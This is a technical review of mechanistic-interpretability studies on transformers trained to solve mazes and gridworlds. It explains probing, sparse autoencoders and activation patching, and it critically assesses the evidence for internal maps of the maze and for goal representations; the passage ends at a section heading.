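# Goal and environment representations in transformers trained on mazes and gridworlds

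## Mazes, gridworlds and the tools for reading a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Transformers are best known as language models, but they can also learn to solve a maze written as text or steer an agent across a small grid of cells. Researchers train small transformers on such tasks, then examine their internal activity for representations of the environment and the goal. An environment representation is activity that encodes facts about the surroundings, such as which cells connect. A goal representation is activity that encodes what the model is heading for and influences its choice of action. The target is the cell or object that the task requires the model to reach. "Goal" and "target" are separate terms because a model may never use the target it is given.

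A model that reliably reaches its target in unfamiliar mazes must hold some facts about the maze and the target. Watching the model move is not enough to determine which of these facts a researcher can find or whether the model uses them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observe that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. An agent may pursue the goal but fail for lack of ability, and one with a different goal may behave as intended when doing so happens to serve that goal.

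### A maze as a graph

A maze in this work is a set of cells with connections between some of the neighbours. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, describe a software library that generates such mazes, and they print a 3 by 3 maze to show how the library stores them. Rows and columns count from zero, so (0,2) is the top right cell. With a start (S) added at (1,0) and a target (T) at (2,0), the maze looks like this:

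```
+---+---+---+
|       |   |
+   +   +   +
| S |       |
+---+---+   +
| T         |
+---+---+---+
```

The same maze as text:

- Connections: (0,0)–(1,0); (0,1)–(1,1); (0,2)–(1,2); (1,2)–(2,2); (0,0)–(0,1); (1,1)–(1,2); (2,0)–(2,1); (2,1)–(2,2)
- Start: (1,0)
- Target: (2,0)
- Path: (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0)

The maze has twelve pairs of neighbouring cells, of which eight are connected and four are separated by walls. One wall is between the start and the target, so the shortest path takes seven moves and passes through every cell except (0,2). Along the way, each cell has only one unused exit except (1,2), where the path can go up to a dead end at (0,2) or down to (2,2). That choice depends only on the target. If the target were (0,2), the first four moves would stay the same and the fifth would go up.

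A model could therefore predict nearly all of this path correctly without using the target. A wrong turn at (1,2) is just as hard to interpret, because the model may not represent the connection, may not represent the target, or may represent both but fail to combine them.

*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) introduced the library and describes several ways it can make mazes. Randomised depth-first search produces mazes without loops, like the example, so exactly one path joins any two cells without doubling back. Another setting opens extra connections at random, which creates loops and sometimes several equally short paths. The library picks the start and target at random from connected cells and finds the shortest path with A*, a standard search algorithm. It can also discard mazes that have very short paths or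 nearly duplicate others. Researchers therefore have a known right answer for every maze, and they can change a single connection or the target and compute the new answer.

### Gridworlds

A gridworld adds an agent that acts step by step. In the version Arghal and colleagues use, the agent occupies one cell of an n × n grid and can move up, down, left or right. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. Walls fill whole cells here, whereas in the maze above they run between cells.

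Many gridworld tasks come from MiniGrid, a library described in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023). Each tile is empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a goal square. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. At each step it receives an image of the tiles in view, the direction it faces, and a short text stating its mission, such as going to an object of a given colour. By default it earns a reward only when it accomplishes the mission.

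An agent may see the whole grid or only the tiles near it, which affects what a researcher can hope to find. A maze written as text puts every connection into the input at once, whereas an agent with a limited view has to carry forward what it saw earlier.

### Inside the transformer

The library turns the example maze into tokens, the units that a transformer reads. Each coordinate is one token. Other tokens stand for a connection, separate one connected pair from the next, and mark where the connection list, the start, the target and the path begin and end. The example comes to about 50 tokens, with the connections in random order. Nothing in the vocabulary indicates that (1,2) is next to (2,2). Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) note in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* that the coordinate tokens enter the model as mutually orthogonal vectors, so a model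 has to learn any spatial structure from the training mazes.

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving out a normalisation step, layer *l* updates the stream at position *i* in two moves:

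$$x_i^{mid} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{h}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{mid} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{mid})$$

The first move belongs to the attention heads, which copy information between positions. Each head computes

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where *d_h* is the size of the head. The matrix *W_QK* scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, and so decides where the head reads from. The matrix *W_OV* decides what the head copies from there. A head can read only from its own position and earlier ones.

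To find a legal move in the example maze, an early head could copy the first cell of each pair onto the second. In the pair (1,2)–(2,2), the token (2,2) would then also carry the label (1,2). When the path reaches (1,2), a head in a later layer could match the current cell to that label and copy (2,2) to the end of the path as a candidate for the next cell. The later head depends on what the early head wrote, so this scheme needs at least two layers.

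The second step is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to a pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. A neuron might respond when the stream holds both the current cell (1,2) and the target (2,0), and add a vector that makes (2,2) more likely as the next cell. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. To produce a path, the researcher takes the most probable token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A complete path or episode generated this way is called a rollout, and nothing in the procedure prevents it from going through a wall.

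Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes, since rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for facts in directions of the stream, because there is no reason to expect each coordinate to represent one fact. Information also stays in the stream until some layer removes it, so a fact can remain there to the end without any component having read it.

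### What a Decision Transformer reads

A Decision Transformer has the same interior and a different input. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, train a transformer on recorded episodes, in which each time step contributes three tokens, in this order: a return-to-go (RTG), an observation (they write "state") and an action. The return-to-go at step *t* is the sum of the rewards *r* from that step to the last step *T*:

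$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The return-to-go, the sum of later rewards, is easy to compute during training because those rewards are already recorded. The model learns to predict, at the observation token, the action that came next in the record. When the model runs by itself, a person supplies the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each new reward from it.

One of their illustrations is a shortest-path task with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal and 0 at the goal. On the example maze, an episode along the shortest path would begin with a return-to-go of −7, and one that wandered into (0,2) and back would begin with −9. Under MiniGrid's default reward, the return-to-go would stay constant during a successful episode because the only reward comes at the end. A requested return specifies a score but no location, so −7 fits many mazes and targets. How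 a trained model responds to a requested return is an empirical question.

### Tools, from weakest to strongest

The linear probe is the easiest tool to use. A researcher records the residual stream at one position and layer for thousands of mazes and labels each record by whether two cells, say (1,2) and (2,2), are connected. The researcher then fits a direction in the stream whose dot product with the activation predicts the label, and tests it on held-out mazes. A high score means that a simple readout of the connection exists, but not that any part of the model performs it.

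*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons to be cautious about probe results. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, and later layers may never use the property. The first problem arises easily in small mazes. Every loop-free maze on nine cells has exactly eight of the twelve possible connections, so a linear probe can work out whether any one connection is present by subtracting the number of others present from eight. The probe could therefore appear to find a connection that the model never computed separately.

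More powerful probes add to the problem because they may learn the task themselves. A large enough network trained on the raw connection list could solve the maze without the transformer. As a partial remedy, Ferrando and colleagues describe training the same probe on randomised labels and comparing the scores. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

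A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose the property in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild an activation *z* from a few active features out of a set larger than the number of dimensions in *z*. Its loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \lVert z - \text{SAE}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h(z) \rVert_1,$$

penalises both a poor reconstruction and heavy use of the features *h(z)*, with *α* setting the balance. The motive is a hypothesis called superposition, that models pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions. A researcher inspects the mazes in which a feature is active and gives the feature a name, perhaps "(1,2) connects to (2,2)".

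A feature's name is an interpretation, and the features may not be the ones the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) says the method assumes that an SAE recovers the true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, and cites a 2025 result in which this assumption failed. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Ferrando and colleagues report one study of language models in which SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance, and another in which these errors changed the model's predictions much more than random noise did. An SAE feature, like a probe direction, shows only that something is decodable, though both give researchers something specific to edit.

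Attribution splits a logit into one contribution per component, which is possible because the final stream is a sum of everything the components added. At the fork in the example, a head with output *c* directly contributes *c* · (*u*₍₂,₂₎ − *u*₍₀,₂₎) to choosing (2,2) over (0,2), where *u* is the final matrix's column for that token. This counts only direct effects, so the early head in the two-head scheme above could score zero even though the later head depends on it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat their own use of the method as correlational, a way to locate heads worth studying. Attention weights explain behaviour even less well, because they show where a head reads but not the effect of what it copies.

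With the remaining tools, the researcher changes an activation during a run and checks whether behaviour changes. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. If the path then breaks, the model was relying on that component for something, but possibly only for the fact that the next token should be a coordinate. Ablation can also push the network into states that never arise in normal use, which can overstate the component's importance. In other cases, ablation understates it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads in language models, which take over when a researcher disables the usual head. In one study, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

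Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on the example maze with target (2,0) and the path written as far as (1,2), and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the same maze and partial path with target (0,2), so that the inputs differ in one token, and replaces one activation with the saved one from the first run. If the prediction changes from (0,2) to (2,2), that activation was enough to redirect the path. To find where the model represents connections, the researcher would keep the target fixed and change the maze. For example, closing (0,0)–(0,1) and opening the wall between (1,0) and (2,0) gives another loop-free maze, in which the target is one move away.

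Patching an activation from a run with the desired behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore that behaviour. The reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can have different results. If two heads must both carry the target, restoring only one doesn't recover the behaviour, but corrupting either one disrupts it. If either head alone is enough, restoring one recovers the behaviour and corrupting one doesn't disrupt it. Both tests' results hold only for the kinds of input the researcher used.

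A patch can also be confined to one direction *u* of unit length, such as a direction that a probe or an SAE supplied:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (h' \cdot u)\,u$$

Here *h* is the activation in the current run and *h′* is the activation from the other run. If editing the direction for one connection makes the model choose a path as though that connection had changed, the model was using what the researcher decoded. An environment representation is a world model if it preserves the structure of the maze and the model uses it in this way.

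Tests for goal representations need one more control. An activation that sends the path from (1,2) to (2,2) may encode the target (2,0), or only the next move computed from it. Inserting the activation into a different maze, where the route from (1,2) to (2,0) begins with another cell, can separate these cases. The path should take the new route if the activation encodes the target, but if it encodes only the move, the model will still tend to output (2,2), even when a wall blocks that move.

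## A whole maze decoded from one token

In 2023, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes written as text, then used linear probes to reconstruct the maze from a single residual stream vector, taken at one token after one layer. This was the first result of its kind for mazes. Later studies changed which conclusions it supports, mainly by testing whether a model uses the map that a probe finds.

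### The method came from Othello

Othello is played on an 8 by 8 board, and each move recolours the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The input contains only the names of squares, without the board or the rules. When Othello-GPT was trained on random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

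Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% when trained on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the random network. The activations seemed to encode the board, but not in a form that a linear probe could decode.

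*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the problem to the labels. Othello-GPT tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which changes every turn even when the disc's colour does not. Labelling squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised the best linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%. A linear probe on a random network scored about 35%, but this is a weak baseline, because guessing each square's most common state at each turn scores 61.8%.

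Both groups also edited the board that their probes had found. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding probe directions to the residual stream, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The evidence for a board inside Othello-GPT therefore consists of accurate decoding, baselines and successful edits, and of these Ivanitskiy and colleagues carried over the decoding to mazes.

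Othello-GPT's task is also harder, because no token records which discs have flipped and the model has to compute the board. A maze solver receives every connection in its input, so a probe can succeed even if the model has only gathered those connections at one token.

### Hallway and jirpy

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained many models and studied two closely. They trained the first, Hallway, on sparse "forkless" mazes, in which no cell has more than two connections. After choosing the correct initial direction, the model only has to follow a corridor. They trained the second, Jirpy, on mazes of varying sizes with forks, where the correct turn depends on the target.

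| | Hallway | Jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | 3 million, forkless | 5 million, with forks |
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 256 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens that training scored | all | path only |
| Parameters | about 1.2 million | about 9.6 million |

The paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the two parameter counts, giving hallway the larger one. A standard transformer layer of width *d* has about 4*d*² parameters in its attention matrices and 8*d*² in its MLP, or 12*d*² in total. Before counting embeddings, hallway's 6 layers of width 128 therefore have 6 × 12 × 128² ≈ 1.2 million parameters, and jirpy's 12 layers of width 256 have 12 × 12 × 256² ≈ 9.4 million. The group's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, also lists the larger count for jirpy.

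### One direction for each wall

All the probes read the residual stream at the marker that opens the path, which is the last token of the prompt and follows the connection list, the start and the target. This token is the same in every maze, so any information in its stream about a particular maze must have come through attention to earlier positions.

For each layer *l*, cell (*x*, *y*) and side of that cell, the researchers fitted one direction *p* and applied a threshold:

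$$R_l \cdot p_l(x, y, \text{side}) > 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wall}$$

Here *R_l* is the residual stream at the marker after layer *l*. A 6 by 6 maze needs 36 × 4 = 144 directions per layer, or 1,728 across jirpy's twelve layers. All 144 directions at a layer are applied to the same vector of 256 numbers.

The input doesn't list walls. The project's early post, *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, explains that a wall is a connection missing from the input's list of connections. A linear probe can still read out walls, because reversing the sign of a readout of "connected" gives a readout of "wall".

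Jirpy's probes were most accurate at layer 2 and got worse in later layers. In the sweep of other models, five solved mazes well and had probe accuracy above 90%. The best layer was layer 2 in four of them and layer 3 in the other. In models that solved mazes poorly, the best layer often came later, and probe accuracy never exceeded 80%.

An early peak is plausible because one attention layer can combine the two cells of each connected pair, and the next can collect those pairs at the marker. The reason training would produce a whole map there is less clear. The correct token after the marker is just the start cell, which can be predicted without knowing the walls. A map at the marker helps only if later positions on the path use it, and the probes do not test that.

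Ivanitskiy and colleagues found related evidence with the Tuned Lens, which learns a linear map from each layer's residual stream to the final one to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. They applied it to the cells along 50 of jirpy's generated paths. After layer 2, cells connected to the current one became more probable relative to cells that were adjacent but not connected. Connectivity therefore begins to affect the prediction at about the depth where the maze can be decoded most accurately, though this too is a correlation.

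### What 90% accuracy is worth

A fully connected 6 by 6 maze without loops has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells, of which 35 are connected and 25 have a wall between them. Each pair has two probes, one from each side, so these pairs account for 120 of the 144 probes. The other 24 cover the outer boundary, where there is always a wall. Probes that ignored the stream and always predicted "wall" on the boundary and "open" inside would be right 24 + 70 = 94 times out of 144, or 65%.

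Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the boundary raises the scores of edge and corner cells. It raises the average only modestly when accuracy is high. If the boundary probes are always right, 90% accuracy overall means 88% on interior sides, where always answering "open" would score 58%.

These figures depend on the test mazes, but the researchers do not state the type or size of the 15,000 mazes they averaged over. If the mazes had loops, made by opening a tenth of the closed walls at random, the guess would score about 69%. If each maze were a single corridor of 18 cells with no forks, answering "wall" everywhere would score 76%, and a probe accuracy of 80% would mean little. A result above 90% beats all of these guesses, but by quite different margins.

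An untrained network would be a harder baseline to beat. With random weights, an attention head that spreads its attention evenly outputs roughly an average of all the earlier tokens. That average reflects how often each cell appears in the connection list, and therefore how many open sides it has. In the 3 by 3 example, (1,2) appears three times and, as an edge cell, has only three neighbours, so all three of those sides must be open. A linear probe could use these counts to beat 65% even if the network had learned nothing about which cells are connected. The paper describes no probe on an untrained model, so it is unclear how much of jirpy's score reflects learning.

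High accuracy on each wall also falls well short of a correct maze. At 92% accuracy on each of the 60 interior pairs, the average reconstruction contains about five mistakes. If errors were independent, the chance of a perfect maze would be

$$0.92^{60} \approx 0.007,$$

which is under 1%. Even odds of a perfect maze would require about 98.9% accuracy per pair. Real errors probably cluster in certain mazes, so perfect reconstructions should be somewhat more common than this. Still, one mistake can matter a great deal. In a maze without loops, a single false wall on the path cuts the start off from the target. "Whole maze" is fair as a description of what the probes cover, but at these accuracies the typical reconstruction has errors in it.

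### Solving mazes without a decodable map

The same probes found no clear map in hallway. The group concludes in its poster that models trained only to follow paths do not form one. This may be right, but two models are weak evidence. Hallway is also about an eighth of jirpy's size, has a residual stream half as wide, and was trained on different mazes. Its training loss covered the whole sequence, while jirpy's covered only the path.

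Hallway has little need for a map at the marker. To follow a corridor, a model can look up each next cell in the connection list as it goes, so the connections can stay spread across the input. A model may still have the information even if one probe fails to read it at one token.

A probe may also fail because it targets the wrong unit, as happened with black and white discs in Othello. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found another example in a transformer trained on Sudoku. Probes for the digit in each cell levelled off at 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. Editing those row, column and box directions changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases. The model's representation follows Sudoku's rules, which apply to rows, columns and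 boxes. A model that only follows corridors might similarly represent something other than individual walls, such as which cells belong to the corridor. No one has shown that hallway does this, but the wall probes would not necessarily detect it.

The sweep gives a more general reason for caution, because some models solved mazes well without a map that the probes could decode. Decodable maps still went with high performance in these models. The very best models had them, and Jirpy ranked first in both performance and decodability. Among the settings that the researchers varied, only stream width and training time seemed to correlate with better performance, and the researchers considered both correlations too weak for firm conclusions.

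### Nearby cells get nearby vectors

The probes concern one particular maze, but the embeddings of the coordinate tokens also come to reflect the grid itself during training. These embeddings start out with no spatial relation to each other. After training, cells that are close together on the grid tend to have embeddings that are close together, though this relationship weakens at longer distances. The researchers measured both distances by summing the absolute differences in each coordinate.

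Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that closeness in the text cannot explain this on its own, because the connection list is in random order. But only the order of the pairs is shuffled. The two cells within a pair are always neighbours, as are consecutive cells on a path. The training text therefore contains plenty of direct evidence about which cells are next to each other, and hallway was even trained to predict the second cell in each pair.

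An embedding is the same in every maze, so it cannot record where the walls are. In the 3 by 3 example, (1,0) and (2,0) are neighbours on the grid but have a wall between them. Hallway also has this geometry but lacks a decodable map, so learning how cells are arranged in general is separate from representing the connections of the current maze.

Closeness between vectors can also reflect shared legal moves rather than distance. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied TaxiGPT, a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The similarity between its vectors for two intersections depends mainly on which moves are legal there, and less on where the intersections are. As a result, when the model confuses two intersections with similar vectors, its next move is often still legal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not test whether the geometry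 of their embeddings affects the path.

### The map and the skill improve together

To see when the map forms, the researchers trained new probes on saved copies of each model from different points in training. Jirpy's probe accuracy and maze-solving performance rose fastest during the same periods. The researchers compare this to grokking, in which a network's performance on unseen examples improves abruptly. Hallway's performance improved without a clear map appearing.

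The later workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), likewise reports that the map forms as generalisation improves sharply. The 2023 paper calls the joint rise "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map plays a part in the model's behaviour. The timing would look the same if jirpy had learned to combine the cells of each pair, and this one change had improved both the path and, as a side effect, the probes' accuracy.

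Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller version of TaxiGPT through training. Its representations of legal moves and of the direction to the destination matured first, and precise representations of the current intersection came later. A single accuracy curve can hide these separate developments. Performance on difficult routes improved as the model represented the current intersection more precisely, though this is also a correlation, from one run.

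### Information that a model may not use

*MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the state behind the data. Jirpy's stream nearly meets this definition. If a world model must also affect what the model does, the wall probes cannot show whether Jirpy has one.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can hold information its task never required. They trained networks that encode sentences as vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences. For one type of network, the probe reached 82.2%, compared with 82.4% when the same type was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for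 guessing. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors, the probe scored 60% to 63%, still above chance.

Maze transformers are trained from scratch, so they carry nothing over from earlier training. But they receive every connection in the maze as input, and attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones whether or not it is useful. Incidental traces of the maze are therefore expected at the marker.

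The usual partial answer is to compare the probe with one trained on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, in which every word has a random label. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the network, because that probe can learn almost any labelling of the words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes.

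*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption, behind control tasks, that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Suppose a researcher gave each possible start cell in the maze a random yes-or-no label. If the marker's stream identifies the start cell, a linear probe could learn all 36 labels perfectly. This would reflect the presence of the start cell in the stream and would cast no doubt on the wall probes. Even an ideal control task only tests whether a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. It does not test whether the transformer uses the information.

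A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data generated from two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. They suggest also predicting the activations from the facts being probed. In a wider version of the simulation, the two numbers explained 99% of the variance in a trained network's activations and about 20% in an untrained one. The same test on jirpy would show whether the maze accounts for most of the variance in the marker's vector or only a small part. A small part could still affect the path, so this test does not replace editing the vector.

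A linear readout of TaxiGPT's vectors for intersections predicted latitude with an *R*² of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for an untrained network of the same design. Beckmann and colleagues also edited the taxi's position in the residual stream to match a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the correct move from the new position. It chose that move in 8% of cases when the edit used a randomly chosen intersection, and never without an edit.

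For those edits, the researchers used directions computed by averaging the stream at each intersection. Directions from a trained linear probe worked in at most 59% of cases, even though the probe identified the current intersection with 98% accuracy.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that the earlier maze work also struggled to change a model's behaviour by editing the directions its linear probes had found. In a new model that, like the earlier ones, learned its own position encoding, they found that each connection involved two features, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. They suggest that a probe's single direction mixes the two, so an edit along it disturbs both. When they instead edited the connection's own feature, which they found with a sparse autoencoder, they could sometimes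 make the model choose a path as though the maze had changed.

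## Maze connections that change the path when edited

Spies and colleagues tested whether maze transformers use their maps by editing the maps in two new models, nicknamed Stan and Terry. They found where each model assembles the maze's connections, isolated features for individual connections, and switched those features on and off while the model solved a maze.

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
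| Position encoding | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Both models learned from loop-free mazes, some fully connected on 5 by 5 cells and some sparsely connected on 6 by 6. Each was the best in a large sweep among models with its type of position encoding, the means by which a transformer keeps track of where a token stands in the text:

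$$\text{Stan: } x_i^0 = t_i + P_i \qquad\qquad \text{Terry: } \text{score}_{ij} = (q_i R_i) \cdot (k_j R_j)$$

Stan adds a learned vector *P_i* for position *i* to the token's embedding *t_i*. Its table of 512 vectors, each 512 numbers long, accounts for the whole difference in parameter count between the two models. Terry rotates the two vectors that an attention head compares, *q_i* and *k_j*, by amounts that grow with their positions. Rotating both by the same amount leaves their dot product unchanged, so the attention score depends on position only through the distance between the tokens. Only Stan's residual stream therefore mixes position vectors with facts about the maze.

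### Gathering each connection at its semicolon

In the input text, each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, the other cell and a semicolon. In the first layer of the two models, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the tokens one or three positions back, which are the connection's two cells.

Stan's heads divide the grid like a chessboard. One prefers "even" cells, whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other two mainly prefer odd cells. Neighbouring cells always have opposite parity, so every connection has exactly one even cell and one odd cell. For the connection (1,2)–(2,2), an odd-cell head can copy (1,2) and the even-cell head can copy (2,2), whichever the text names first. The vector that the heads write at the semicolon is then a weighted sum over heads *h* and the two cells *c*:

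$$e = \sum_{h,\,c} a_c^h\; t_c\, W_{OV}^h$$

The model's weights support this account. Spies and colleagues compared the semicolon's query vector with the key vectors of the cell tokens and found the same chessboard pattern. The heads also write larger vectors for the cells they attend to more strongly. Terry's heads are harder to describe, because each seems to specialise in even or odd cells only in certain regions of the grid.

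### One feature per connection, or two

The researchers next trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's residual stream after the first layer, with four times as many features as the stream has dimensions. About 21 features were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction left the average token error unchanged in both models. This is stronger evidence of a good reconstruction in Stan, where replacing the stream with zeros raised the error from 6.35 to 8.61. In Terry, zeros raised it only from 8.18 to 8.52, so a poor reconstruction might also have had little effect.

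To find the feature for a connection, they first compared mazes with and without it. This worked only in some cases, because adding a connection can also change the path, which changes the features that represent the path. For each connection, they then trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of thresholds to the features. The tree used the features at a single semicolon to predict whether that semicolon followed the connection. They trained each tree on 10,000 examples, half of them positive.

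In Terry, one feature was nearly always enough, but in Stan, edits required both the connection's own feature and a generic feature shared by all connections. A second SAE trained on Stan produced the same two features. Spies and colleagues suspect that the generic feature exists because Stan separates position from maze facts imperfectly. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model of each kind, and the two models also have different numbers of attention heads.

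At least in Stan, the features match what the heads write, but the match is close only after subtracting 0.6 of the generic feature from each specific one, a figure chosen to maximise the similarity. The researchers also tested the connection by patching, which needs no such adjustment. They replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the maze connection. The features for even and odd cells responded when they patched the heads that the attention patterns had implicated. Patching also changed Terry's features, but the heads did not have clearly separate roles.

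A little algebra shows how Stan's pair of features could spoil edits along probe directions. Suppose a probe's direction is

$$p = s + k\,g,$$

where *s* is the specific feature's direction and *g* the generic one's. Adding *p* at every semicolon switches on the new connection, but it also shifts the generic feature by *k* everywhere, including at the semicolons that represent other connections. If later layers read a connection from both features together, the edit damages the rest of the map. In Terry there is no generic feature to disturb, so edits along a probe's direction should work. Spies and colleagues did not report that comparison. The earlier probes also read a different token, the marker that opens the path, and a map there may have little effect on the path whatever direction an edit takes.

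### Opening and closing walls

To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to its highest value in a small dataset. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. They made the edit at every semicolon, put the altered reconstruction back into the residual stream after the first layer, and let the model generate a path. They ran 200 examples for each connection and scored only those the model had solved before the edit. An edit counted as a success if the model then behaved as the altered maze required.

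Switching on feature 250 in Terry made the model choose a path as though (1,2) and (1,3) were connected. Adding connections worked better than removing them in Terry, though the paper gives the rates only in a chart. In Stan, 35% of additions succeeded and every removal failed.

A 35% success rate is stronger evidence than it may seem, because when the new connection shortens the route, the correct path must cross a wall at that connection, and an edit that merely disrupted Stan would rarely produce such a path. If the connection does not shorten the route, however, the correct path stays the same, so an edit with no effect would also count as a success. A control that switches on a randomly chosen feature would show how much these cases contribute to the success rate. Beckmann and colleagues ran this kind of control on TaxiGPT, but Spies and colleagues do not describe one.

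In a loop-free maze, closing a connection on the path leaves no path, so the test mazes had an extra connection for the edit to remove. Their text was therefore longer than any in Stan's training, and Stan could not solve them even before the edit. Its failed removals are thus not evidence about its features, and the evidence that adding connections is easier than removing them comes only from Terry.

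### Why adding might be easier in Terry

Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformer relies more on the presence of connections than on their absence. This is consistent with the input format, which lists only connections and never walls. But the test's design could produce the same difference in several other ways.

One difference between adding and removing a connection is the size of the edit. A missing connection has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers turned on its feature at every semicolon. In a fully connected 5 by 5 maze, this adds the connection 24 times at maximum strength, whereas a real connection appears once. Removing a connection usually changes only one semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. Strength also matters, since most additions became less effective when the researchers used a fixed value of 10 instead. Adding the connection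 at a single semicolon would be a fairer comparison with removal.

Terry may also have other copies of a connection. A removal clears the feature at the semicolon, but the two cell tokens are still in the text, and a later head could read them again. Adding one copy could then redirect the path even if deleting one copy does not. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) similarly suggest that a transformer may read and write its world model at several layers, so an effective edit would have to change several of them. Repeating the removals at later layers and at the cell tokens would test whether Terry has such copies.

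The correct answers also differ in length, because opening a wall can only shorten the best route and closing a connection can only lengthen it. In the 3 by 3 example maze, opening the wall between (1,0) and (2,0) cuts the path from seven moves to one, and closing it restores the seven-move path. If an edited model chose correctly 95% of the time at each step, it would complete the one-move path in 95% of cases and the seven-move path in about 70% (0.95⁷). Some of the asymmetry could therefore appear even if the edits were equally effective. Comparing only the first move where the two routes differ would remove this effect.

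All three possibilities are at least as simple as a special reliance on presence, and none of the published tests rules them out.

### A connection that Stan can use but not read

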